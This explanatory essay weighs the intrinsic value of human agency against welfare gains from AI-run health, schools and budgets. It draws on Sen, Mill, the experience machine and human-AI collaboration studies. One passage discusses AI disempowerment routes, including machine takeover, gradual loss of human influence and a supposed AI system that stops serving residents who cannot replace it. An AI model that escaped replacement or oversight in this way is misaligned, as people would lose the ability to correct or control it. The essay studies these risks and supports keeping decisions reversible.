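# Weighing the intrinsic value of human agency against better outcomes

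## The choice to be judged and the terms it needs

Agency is deciding, acting and achieving things by one's own efforts, together with the power to do so. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for them. People who can decide things for themselves tend to use that ability to improve their lives, so agency and welfare usually rise and fall together, and much practical policy can favour both. Choosing between them becomes hard to avoid once somebody else can look after a person's interests better than that person can. Parents have long been in that position with small children, and advanced AI systems could be in it with nearly all adults, across most of what adults do.

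How much a loss of agency should count against a gain in welfare is a question of value, and partly an old one. Philosophers since Aristotle have discussed the place of free choice in a good life, and economists have argued over whether freedom is good in itself or good for what it brings. AI adds a practical difficulty because the usual reason for leaving people in charge of their own affairs, that they run them best, weakens as machines improve. Anyone who still wants people in charge needs another reason and has to say how strong it is.

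### One region, three plans

A hypothetical region must choose among three plans for running its health care, schools and public budget. Under the self-run plan, people make the decisions and do the work. Under the shared plan, AI systems propose diagnoses, draft lessons and forecast spending, while clinicians, teachers and elected councillors make the larger decisions and keep a good part of the work. Under the AI-run plan, AI systems decide and carry out nearly everything, and residents receive the services. The decisions left to residents are mostly private ones, such as whom to see, what to cook and what to do with a free evening.

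| Plan | Welfare per person (W, no ceiling) | Agency per person (A, 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-run | 70 | 80 |
| Shared | 80 | 60 |
| AI-run | 85 | 20 |

Nobody can measure such numbers in a real region, but they can be used to clarify what the disagreement is about. W excludes agency itself. If people who run their own clinics are healthier or more cheerful for it, those benefits count under W because they are results, while the deciding and doing count under A. Without this rule, the same good could be counted twice.

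The AI-run plan gives the most welfare and the self-run plan the most agency. Moving from the self-run plan to the shared plan gains 10 points of welfare and loses 20 of agency. Moving from the shared plan to the AI-run plan gains only 5 more points of welfare and loses another 40 of agency. Someone could reasonably accept the shared plan and refuse the AI-run one, so "for or against AI" is a poor description of the region's decision.

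*The Standard of Living* (1985), by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, helps explain why the table does not settle the matter. It splits any evaluation into two questions: what are the objects of value, and how valuable are they? A list of valuable things already permits some rankings, because an option is better if it has more of something on the list and no less of anything else. Sen calls this the dominance partial ordering. It is partial because it cannot rank two options when one has more of one good and less of another. In the regional case, it cannot rank any pair of plans. If agency is removed from the list, however, the ranking becomes complete, with the AI-run plan on top. Whether agency belongs on the list therefore matters a great deal, even before anyone argues about its weight.

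### Why the choice is no longer hypothetical

The AI-run plan assumes that AI systems can do skilled work better than the people who do it now, and for some skilled work they already can. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents (language models with tools, such as web search and the means to write and run code) on 50 unpublished research problems with checkable answers, supplied by specialists across theoretical physics. The agents received no human hints. The best of them, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. The whole set cost about $116, a little over $2 a problem. A world expert in the right speciality could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialities would need considerably longer. Astra at first seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when the experts looked again, they found the errors in their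 own solutions.

Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher extends a known result with known techniques. Their impression, which they have not measured, is that current agents pick dull questions when left to choose and are poor at switching from a problem that is too hard to an easier one that is equally interesting, so physicists still have to set the direction. A physics calculation is also not much like a school budget, where people disagree about what a right answer would be. The result therefore establishes that accuracy and price are no longer reasons to keep people on one demanding kind of expert work, but not that an AI system could run the region. Agents are no longer limited to routine problems, however. They have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, sometimes at the prompting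 of people with no formal mathematical expertise.

Until recently, some of the problems would have made good first projects for young researchers, giving them both training and an original result. Chandra and colleagues now think it inappropriate to assign them to beginners unless everyone understands that the point is to work through the problem, not to obtain the answer. Physics as a body of knowledge is no worse off, since the answer arrives sooner and costs two dollars, but the student loses the chance to discover something nobody knew. Even if the student can get equally good training another way, that loss raises on a small scale the question of whether human agency has value apart from the outcomes it produces.

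### Four things that go by the name of agency

Writers use "agency" to mean choosing between options, acting with effort and skill, achieving what one set out to achieve, or having power over what happens. Ordinary work combines all four. A baker decides to make rye bread, kneads the dough, takes a good loaf out of the oven, and could have made something else. But any of the four can be missing when others are present.

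Choice can be missing even when a person acts and gets what she wanted. In *Sen and Nussbaum*, the philosopher Lori Keleher (2014) describes a voter who intends to vote for a certain candidate, but armed supporters of that candidate then force her to do it. She casts the vote she intended, but the supporters have taken the decision away from her. Action can also be missing, as when a patient chooses an operation and sleeps through it.

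People can work towards a goal and not achieve it, and a goal can also be met without their effort. A gardener may plan, dig and water all spring and still lose the crop to hail. In another of Keleher's cases, Alex wants a chocolate cake and does nothing to get one, but the goal is met because Bailey happens to bake one, perhaps after picking up the wrong cake mix.

Power is the hardest of the four to see, because a person can hold it without using it and can lack it while living in comfort. Keleher describes a woman with a nice house, plenty to eat and good clothes who is not free to choose how to dress or to invite anyone for a meal, and who may lose the use of it all when her husband dies. She has access to these resources but no control over them. Sen's comparison of fasting with starving illustrates power that a person has but doesn't use. Two people may be equally undernourished, but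 the one who is fasting could eat.

This affects how to read the A column, because Sen uses "agency" more broadly than the definition at the head of this section does. In Keleher's account of Sen's scheme, a person has an agency success whenever her objectives come about, whether or not she played any part, and the successes she helped to produce are a subset of these. Keleher objects that the broad version does not measure agency at all. When Bailey bakes the cake Alex wanted, that reflects Bailey's agency, not any power of Alex's. The objection seems right. On the broad version, an AI system that brought about everything the residents wanted would give them a very high agency score, and the conflict between W and A would disappear merely because of how agency was defined. A therefore counts what people do by their own efforts, along with their power to do it.

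Sen's "effective freedom" is an awkward case in between. Other people control what happens, but they do what a person would have chosen, because she would have chosen it. Keleher's example is a will. Relatives who bury a man in the family plot because he asked for it are carrying out his intention, though he can no longer act on it himself. A well-built AI-run region might offer its residents this kind of freedom, with the system acting as it does because that is what they want. Residents would then get what they want through much more than luck, but they would still decide and do very little, which is why A stays at 20 in the table. Readers who think effective freedom is most of what matters in agency will find the 20 too harsh, because they disagree about which part of agency is valuable.

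The opposite mistake is to treat every extra bit of activity as a gain. The philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" image of the person, on which life is valuable only so far as people actively choose most facets of it. Being well looked after by somebody else would then not count. Pettit (2001) thinks this criticism would be damaging if accurate. But it does not fit everything Sen holds, since he warns against overlooking the value of being left unbothered. Keleher gives the example of the postal service. A person who had to decide which van collects each letter and which airport it goes through would have many more decisions to make and a worse life. So A should track control and effort over things that people have reason to care about, and it should not fall when machines sort the residents' mail.

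### Well-being and agency in Sen's account

Sen's best-known treatment of the relation between well-being and agency is *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (Sen 1985), the text of his 1984 Dewey Lectures. Sen holds that these are two perspectives on a person and that neither can subsume the other. The well-being perspective concerns how well her life goes, while the agency perspective concerns her goals and values, which need not include her own comfort.

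The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates the gap between agency and well-being with someone who gives up a promising career to fight for global justice. The work takes her to some of the most insecure places on earth and brings no steady income, so she is worse off than if she had kept the career. She still values the freedom to do it because it expresses her agency. An observer would have to call her decision a mistake if they looked only at her well-being, and would overlook what she gave up if they looked only at her agency. Well-being can also rise without agency. News of a peace agreement in a distant country can make a person happier, and so raise her well-being on Sen's account, even though she did nothing to bring it about. Sen also observes that in everyday life people can be happy without much freedom, or have plenty of freedom without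 achieving much.

Sen combines this distinction with another, between what a person achieves and what she is free to achieve. That yields four items: the well-being she has, her freedom to attain well-being, the goals she has realised, and her freedom to pursue goals. Sen treats the freedom to choose as part of how well off somebody is, which is why he ranks the person who fasts above the person who starves. The regional table differs from his scheme in one way, by counting that freedom under A instead of W. This classification does not imply that Sen was wrong about what well-being includes, and if having a choice makes a person's life better, the improvement still counts in the comparison of plans.

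### Disempowerment without a hostile machine

Many writers on AI would say that the AI-run plan disempowers the region's residents. The word tends to suggest machines seizing control, and *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) is mostly about that possibility, but it begins by naming other routes. A group of people might use AI systems to take power from everyone else. Or people might use AI in so many places that the world becomes too complex for humans to understand or meaningfully shape. This second route doesn't require anyone to intend disempowerment, and the region could follow it through a series of individually sensible purchases.

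Bales separates three senses of disempowerment. *Domination* means that someone holds illegitimate power over others. The power must be illegitimate, as the example of an honourable basketball coach shows. The coach decides on training and positions, but with the players' consent and for the good of their skills and careers, so it would be odd to say that this disempowers them. *Incapacitation* means that people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, which includes food and shelter but also social ties and meaningful pursuits. *Disenfranchisement* means that human beings lose their influence over the course of their civilisation.

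If the residents agreed to the AI-run plan, can revoke it, and have a system that answers to their interests, then the system is much like the coach, and "domination" is the wrong word. That changes if they cannot revoke the plan, perhaps even if the system never acts against them, because on one philosophical view the mere ability to control people illegitimately counts as domination. Incapacitation would be partial at most, since everyone has food, a home and friends, though some people found meaning in the work that the AI systems now do. "Disenfranchisement" fits best, at least on the scale of one region, because people now make few of the decisions that shape the place. Disenfranchisement accounts for most of the fall in A from 80 to 20, and the loss of skilled work accounts for much of the rest.

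Bales mostly sets aside the question of how bad any of this would be, noting that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society differs from a loss of democratic control. This is useful because calling the residents disempowered describes what has happened to them without settling how bad it is. Some writers also expect a gradual loss of influence to reduce people's welfare later on, but that is a prediction about outcomes and belongs under W.

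### Valuing agency for itself or for its results

Something has instrumental value when it is worth having because of what it leads to, and intrinsic value when it is worth having for its own sake. Money is the standard example of a purely instrumental good. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) opens with a passage in which Aristotle calls wealth "merely useful". A thing can also have both kinds of value. Most people want good health because it lets them work and travel, but they would still want it on a day when they planned to do neither. Sen argues that freedom is obviously useful, and that its usefulness should not stop anyone from asking whether it is also an end.

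Sen uses a case from consumer theory to show what difference the answer makes. A shopper can afford many different baskets of goods and picks the one she likes best. Suppose all the others are removed and only her favourite is left. Standard theory counts her as just as well off as before, since she gets the same basket. If having a choice is worth something in itself, she has lost something that the theory leaves out. The case isolates the point in dispute because it removes her choice without changing the outcome. It does not prove that she has lost anything, and an economist who sees no intrinsic value in choice can still say that she hasn't.

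The left and the right are each divided on whether freedom is valuable mainly for its results. Sen reads Milton Friedman as defending economic freedom mainly because it is so productive, and finds the same kind of reasoning in the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who justified individual freedoms by the income and utility that a planned economy could get from them. James Buchanan, a free-market economist, thought there was no general defence of democracy based on its results, and argued for it on other grounds. Like Karl Marx, he treated liberty as more than a means.

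Three positions on the regional case follow from these terms. On the absolute-priority view, no gain in welfare can make up for a loss of agency, an ordering that philosophers call lexical. On the limited-weight view, agency is worth something in itself, but a large enough gain in welfare can outweigh its loss. On the purely instrumental view, agency matters only for its results, so A adds nothing once W includes them.

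If agency has absolute priority, the self-run plan is best, and it would still be best if the AI-run plan offered a welfare of 8,500 instead of 85. On the purely instrumental view, the AI-run plan is best, provided the welfare figures are right, and would be even if A fell to zero. If agency has limited weight, any of the three plans can come out best, depending on how many points of welfare a point of agency is worth.

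## Count what human involvement does for the outcome

Suppose a hospital keeps a doctor in charge of every diagnosis, and the doctor catches a mistake that would have killed a patient. The patient's survival is an outcome, so it belongs under W. Any further credit for having a human make the decision needs a separate argument. Anyone weighing agency against welfare should therefore start with what human involvement does for the outcome, and then ask whether it has any value beyond that.

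Practical benefits also shape people's intuitions. Nearly everyone has lived in a world where adults ran their own affairs better than anybody else could, so a strong feeling that people should stay in charge may only reflect how useful that has been. This makes the feeling weak evidence that agency is good in itself. There are at least six practical reasons for keeping people involved, and better AI weakens some of them much more than others.

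### Knowing and discovering what one wants

In *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, the fourth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that nobody may stop an adult from doing what he chooses with his own life for his own benefit. One reason he gives is that a person cares about his own well-being more than almost anyone else does, while society's interest in him is "fractional, and altogether indirect". The other is that even the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders can.

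The argument applies to fewer cases than people often assume. Mill, in *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, the chapter before, defends acting on one's opinions only at one's own risk. That covers a resident's choice of diet or career, but not a surgeon's insistence on operating by hand, which puts the patient at risk. In the regional case, Mill's reasons apply mainly to the private decisions that even the AI-run plan leaves to residents.

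A person loses her advantage in knowledge one kind of decision at a time, as a system becomes able to predict better than she can how an option will turn out for her. She will still feel her own pain more directly than any machine does, but she can tell the machine about it. She keeps her advantage in motive until she has good reason to believe that the system serves her interests and not its owner's, and the system's greater skill is not such a reason.

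People also find out what they want by choosing. A student enrols in law, drops it after a term and discovers that she loves geology. A system that placed her according to her stated preferences would have kept her in law. A better system might predict her interest in geology, and could enrol her in a trial class, so she needs experience more than choice. Some preferences, however, seem to come partly from the choosing. A person who commits herself to a city may come to care about it because she picked it, in which case she had no settled preference for a system to detect beforehand. This reason for human involvement holds even if prediction improves, though it applies more to large personal decisions than to hospital rotas.

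Mill also quotes the Prussian writer Wilhelm von Humboldt, who held that the end of man is the fullest and most harmonious development of his powers. This makes development itself the goal, so it is not a practical reason, and development counts under W only through its effects.

### Catching the machine's mistakes

The most common argument for keeping a "human in the loop" is that people catch errors. Experiments can test this, but the result depends on whether they compare the human-AI team with people alone or with the AI system alone. The team may do better than the people would alone but worse than the system would alone.

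Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores spread, in which 0.5 is a medium-sized effect. On average, people and AI together did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

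One experiment they reviewed shows both patterns. When sorting bird images, people alone got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they reviewed, so nothing corrected them when they overruled it wrongly.

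Most of that evidence concerns older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled separate parts of the task, though the analysis cannot establish whether dividing the work caused the improvement.

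A fact-checking experiment shows in more detail when people can improve on an AI's judgment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked members of the public to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. Participants could search the web, and in the main version they also saw the probability that each statement was true according to OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model. When that probability was 50%, meaning the AI could only guess, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI. They failed to do so mostly because they overrated their own information, and only a little because they distrusted the AI.

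The best arrangement was therefore to let the AI decide where its confidence was fairly high and leave the rest to people. In a live test, this got 74.9% of statements right, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% for people who saw its estimate and made every decision themselves. Agarwal and colleagues then used their data on how people respond to AI estimates to predict what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026.

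| Estimated result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with AI advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best split between AI and people | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people in the best split | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Before rounding, the gain from keeping people involved falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. People still handle about one statement in seven, but they barely beat the machine on most of those. The Sol column relies on the untested assumption that people would react to a given probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. The participants were also amateurs, and professional fact-checkers might handle a larger share. But the table may understate Sol's accuracy, because 12 of the 20 supposed errors that the researchers audited came from wrong or ambiguous labels in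 the database.

People also have less reason to check a machine's answer when they expect it to be right. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and judge the applicants' mathematical ability, which he could check against real test scores. He randomly gave them no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one, and told them how accurate it was. Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on an application with no AI or with the 85% system, and roughly 30 seconds with the 75% system.

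The experiment's accuracy results are less striking than its reputation suggests. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, about 75.4% with the weaker system and about 74.4% with the stronger one. The one-point gap between the two systems could easily be due to chance. The weaker system's advantage was clearer on a ten-point scale that also reflected recruiters' confidence, but even there it was only borderline statistically significant.

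People have drawn opposite lessons from this. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* recommends designing tools that keep workers alert, for instance by flagging uncertain cases. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters using a system with 85% accuracy were only 74% accurate, so the employer would have done best to remove them. He also doubts that the accuracy difference would replicate, partly because the instructions described the two systems with different words of praise as well as different percentages. Collins seems right about removal for this task, since even recruiters with the perfect system followed it only about 85% of the time and made mistakes as a result.

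Some evidence from medicine points the other way. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than either doctors or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different kinds of error, which partly cancelled out. People can therefore improve the outcome even when they are less accurate than the AI, provided that the judgments are combined sensibly instead of one person having a veto.

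Catching errors stops being a reason to involve humans in a task once nobody can identify cases where human judgment would still improve the result. Some tasks are near or past that point, as in the physics test by Chandra and colleagues, where several of the errors were the experts' own. Humans should remain useful for longer in checking whether a system is pursuing the right goal. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn of AI output that scores well on what people measure but misses what they meant. A school system could raise test scores in a way that parents hate, and their complaints would be evidence of the mistake, but complaining takes far less involvement than running the school.

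### Keeping skills for when systems fail

If the region's hospital software goes down for a week, nurses who have sorted patients by urgency themselves can keep the wards open, but nurses who have only watched a machine do it may not be able to. Catalini and colleagues call this problem the "Missing Junior Loop". They argue that people build expertise through routine junior work, so automating that work removes the people who could later have checked or replaced the machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop paying for training in work they expect AI to take over, before AI can actually do it. Both arguments are theoretical and come without measurements of how much skill a society would lose, though some experiments suggest that people persist less at tasks after using AI.

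More reliable systems need a backup less often. But as people get out of practice and the region relies on the systems for more, each failure does more damage, so the value of a human reserve could rise for a while even as failures become rarer. This reason for keeping people in reserve no longer applies once a second system can take over as well as people could. That system would have to fail at different times and for different reasons than the first, but Catalini and colleagues expect AI systems that check one another to share blind spots.

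Even at its strongest, this reason supports keeping a small reserve of skilled people, like a fire brigade. The region might need a tenth of its clinicians to practise regularly without AI. It would not need most residents to do skilled work, so the reserve would raise the average A score only slightly.

### Autonomy and happiness

In their self-determination theory, the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argue that people do well when they can satisfy three basic needs: autonomy, competence (being effective at things) and relatedness (close ties to others). If this is right, people who lose control of their work and surroundings may become less happy even as the services they receive improve.

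In the theory, autonomy means acting willingly, in a way one endorses. It doesn't require doing things alone or making many decisions. A resident who gladly lets a machine do her tax return has lost no autonomy in this sense, while a clinician who must sign off on treatments he doesn't understand may have lost a good deal. So the theory gives no reason to expect happiness to fall along with the A column. Competence may be at greater risk under the AI-run plan, because residents would have fewer chances to be good at something other people need.

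This reason still holds if machines become more accurate, because it doesn't depend on people being better than machines. It would weaken if people could meet the same needs elsewhere, such as in sport or voluntary work. Either way, the AI-run plan's 85 already includes the effects of any boredom and lost pride.

### Institutions that need people

The last reason concerns power. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present. They attribute this partly to deliberate action, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems need human work and thought to function, so they cannot neglect people too badly for too long. If AI supplies the work and thought, people lose that second protection. Deliberate action also loses much of its force because, for example, a strike achieves little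 if machines can do the strikers' jobs.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and for over a century about 60% of national output has gone to pay for labour. People mostly earn money by producing things for others, and their spending steers production towards what people want. If AI replaces their labour and nobody redistributes the gains, they lose income and, with it, influence over what the economy makes.

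States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged governments to provide schooling and extend political rights, and that it limited even dictators, whose police could refuse orders. The closest existing case they cite is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to its citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, with automated police, would depend on its citizens even less. Culture was protected because ideas needed people to hold and spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Ideas that AI systems produce and pass on would not face that limit.

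Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not keep one another in check, because repairing one can weaken another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, for example, it solves the problem of lost wages, but citizens then depend on the state for their living, and the state no longer needs their taxes for revenue. Firms and governments adopt AI because they would otherwise fall behind their rivals, so all of this can happen without anyone plotting it, even if each AI system does exactly what its operator asked.

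The process could also look like success for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while losing influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. During the first phase, a region could have less crime and better public services, and its residents might correctly report a welfare of 85 while losing the means to defend it.

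The argument is contested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms in such scenarios and identifies their shared assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Some cases also fit the argument poorly. Norway is rich in oil and has remained a healthy democracy, although it was a democracy before it found the oil. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work and still receive good support from the state. But they can vote, and they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, so their position may not show what would happen if hardly anyone's work mattered. Kulveit and colleagues have described a plausible mechanism, but they have not shown how strong it is or how well good laws could resist it.

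Unlike the error-catching reason, this one grows stronger as AI improves, because institutions then need people less. It is a stronger argument for giving people real control, such as the power to remove those in charge, cut off funds or switch a system off, than for keeping them in jobs. Forcing hospitals to employ clinicians they could do without would give the clinicians little bargaining power, because a strike would not hurt the hospitals.

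### The regional case with agency at zero weight

On the purely instrumental view, the AI-run plan is best because its welfare is 85, compared with 80 for the shared plan and 70 for the self-run plan. But its welfare is 85 only if it works. Suppose that the AI-run plan alone has a chance *p* of ending at a welfare of 0, perhaps because the system stops serving the residents and they can no longer replace it. Its expected welfare is then 85 × (1 − *p*).

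This exceeds 80 only if *p* is below 5/85, or about 5.9%. It exceeds 70 only if *p* is below 15/85, or about 17.6%.

| Chance of ending at 0 | Expected welfare, AI-run plan | Order of the plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85 | AI-run, shared, self-run |
| 5% | 80.75 | AI-run, shared, self-run |
| 10% | 76.5 | Shared, AI-run, self-run |
| 20% | 68 | Shared, self-run, AI-run |

Someone who gives agency no value at all can therefore still reject the AI-run plan because of a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Its gain over the shared plan is only 5 points, so a small risk cancels it. The self-run plan never comes first in the table. An instrumentalist would choose it only if the shared plan had a risk of its own above 12.5%.

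The threshold depends on the assumptions. If failure would leave residents at 40 instead of 0, the AI-run plan beats the shared plan whenever *p* is below 11.1%. If the shared plan also has a 2% chance of ending at 0, the threshold rises from 5.9% to about 7.8%. Risk-averse residents would set a lower threshold than any of these. Nobody can estimate *p* for a real society to within a few points, so the calculation cannot settle which plan to choose. It does show that an instrumentalist should work on keeping the decision reversible. If residents can return to the shared plan within a year of a failure, they lose roughly a year instead of everything, so the power to reverse the decision is worth a lot even to someone who sees no value in power itself.

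### How far the instrumental view goes

The purely instrumental view is more attractive than its name suggests, because it doesn't require handing everything to machines as soon as they are more accurate. Its supporters can keep people on the cases where they still add something, maintain a reserve of practised clinicians, count the happiness of being in control, and insist that residents be able to dismiss the system. They can also explain why people prize agency so highly. Running one's own life has been useful for so long that people would probably have come to treasure it, as misers do money, even if it were only a means.

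Instrumentalists also have a moral point. When a clinician keeps a decision that a machine would have made better, the patient suffers the consequences. It is hard to tell the patient's family that the clinician's agency was worth it, and an instrumentalist never has to. Dell'Acqua concludes that, for his own task, people should take no part where an algorithm is perfect.

Critics object that this view would eventually give up all human involvement, one task after another, once AI became reliable. Instrumentalists can answer that accuracy is only one of their reasons for keeping people involved, and that the need for control and the danger of unaccountable institutions would remain. That is a good answer for any society likely to exist soon, but it depends on facts that could change. If the AI-run region had an unbreakable guarantee that its system would always serve the residents, and they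 were just as content without making decisions, there would be no practical reason left to involve them.

These residents still run their private lives. Suppose they could hand those decisions to the system as well, lowering A from 20 to 0 and raising welfare from 85 to 85.1. An instrumentalist must call this an improvement. Anyone who disagrees has to name something the residents would lose that the welfare score of 85.1 doesn't already include.

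## Test whether agency matters apart from its results

To find out whether agency is worth anything in itself, it helps to hold the end result fixed, change only how it came about, and see whether anything of value has changed. Residents who hand over their last private decisions for a tenth of a point of welfare don't provide this test, because they live slightly better as well as deciding less. In Sen's example, a shopper loses every basket except the one she would have picked anyway, so she has less choice but the same result.

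Suppose two villages each get a new footbridge. In the first, the residents argue about where it should go, draw up a design and build it over a summer. In the second, an AI system puts up an identical bridge overnight. Many people will feel that the first village has something the second lacks. But the villages also differ in results, because the residents who built their own bridge learned some carpentry, made friends and can now do their own repairs. A fair comparison has to give the second village an equally enjoyable summer, as many new friendships and an equally dependable repair service. If some of the feeling remains even then, that is evidence that agency has value of its own, but if it disappears, the feeling was about the results.

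Hidden results can also bias readers toward the machine's bridge. A reader who pictures blisters, quarrels and a crooked handrail may prefer it without having considered agency at all. Even if an author declares the results equal, readers keep imagining what they have learned to expect from experience. This problem has persisted through fifty years of argument over a single thought experiment.

### The experience machine

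In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. One of his reasons was that people want to do certain things, and a person in the tank does nothing. The machine is a harder test than the two bridges because it offers better experiences, not just equal ones.

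Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, put Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality to the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of those who refused the machine had disregarded part of the set-up, for example by worrying that it would break down. Some mentioned responsibilities to other people, although Nozick stipulates that everyone else can plug in too. A 2018 study by Löhr found failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and in 39% of the laypeople who did.

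In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested a reversed version of Nozick's experience machine, an idea Adam Kolber had proposed in 1994. In this version, you learn that your entire life has been a computer program and are asked whether you would like to be unplugged. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most of them should choose to be unplugged. When De Brigard told participants that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 chose it. When the real life was that of a millionaire in Monaco, half did. He attributed the results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still defends that explanation and adds risk aversion.

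We learn little from the prison version, since anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The Monaco version is more of a challenge, but the machine is now the status quo, so the same bias favours it. Leaving also means losing everyone one knows. *Experience machine experiments* recounts Basil Smith's argument that a wish to keep existing relationships may explain the reversed results, and that this wish can be perfectly rational.

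Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides. His students advised a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. He asked them to ignore the effects on other people and assume that the machine always worked. This time 54.5% recommended the machine. Weijers concludes that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter to well-being.

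Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replies that a person can value reality and still recommend the machine to Boris, because it offers him so much more pleasure. The gap between the prison and Monaco results suggests that many people weigh reality against pleasure. Rowland therefore made the machine life and the real life equally happy, and asked 81 people online which one Boris should choose. Of the 81, 73 said reality.

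| Scenario | Share choosing real life |
|---|---|
| Nozick's machine, for oneself (Weijers) | 84% |
| Already in the machine, real life in prison (De Brigard, 2010) | 13% |
| Already in the machine, real life as a millionaire (De Brigard, 2010) | 50% |
| Boris, machine life far more enjoyable (Weijers) | 45.5% |
| Boris, both lives equally happy (Rowland) | 90% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses Rowland's result because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh. Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Indifferent participants would also have split roughly evenly between the two answers. The encyclopedia's other objection, which it calls the freebie problem, is stronger. If people give up nothing by choosing reality, even someone who is nearly sure that it has no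 value should choose it, just in case. Rowland's version can therefore show that people give reality some value, or at least suspect that it has some, but not how much. In the version with unequal pleasure, choosing reality meant accepting less pleasure, and roughly half the students were unwilling to give up that much.

All of this concerns agency only indirectly, because the tank also deprives its users of the truth and of real company. Residents of the AI-run region know where they are, and their friends exist. Weijers's notes include a more direct comparison. In an earlier run of the experiment, the text said that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124 students (60%) recommended it. In the later run, people in the machine only felt as if they made decisions, and 54.5% of students recommended it. We would expect a drop if real decisions matter, but this one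 is only six points, between two different groups of students, and could easily be chance.

In a 2018 experiment, Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that brings pleasure without changing how a person perceives the world. The share accepting the offer rose from 29% to 53%. Someone on the pill can still build a real bridge, so the result fits the idea that people care about actually doing things. But a pill is also much less alarming than a tank, which may explain some of the increase.

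### Hedonism and the suspicion that control merely pays

Hedonists about welfare hold that only pleasure makes a life go well for the person living it, and only pain makes it go badly. They have to say that the two villages are equally well off if they are equally happy. The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are all deceiving him for personal gain. His life feels exactly like that of a man who really is loved and respected, so hedonists have to say that the two men are equally well off. Most people think the second man is better off.

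For the equal-happiness version of the machine, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that readers prefer the real life because it contributes something to the world, which is a moral judgment and not one about the person's own welfare. This explanation is plausible, since nobody outside the tank benefits from an imaginary novel. It also shows why a test of agency should hold the results equal for everybody, not only for the person who acts. In the two villages, both bridges carry the same people across the same river, so a remaining preference for the first village would need another explanation.

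Hedonism about welfare is also narrower than its opponents sometimes assume, because it covers only what is good *for* someone. A person could accept it and still think that agency has another kind of value, much as people value the survival of a rare beetle without thinking it makes anyone's life more pleasant. To deny that agency has any intrinsic value, a hedonist needs the stronger claim that only pleasure is worth having, and only pain worth avoiding, for its own sake. That claim may be true, but it needs a separate argument.

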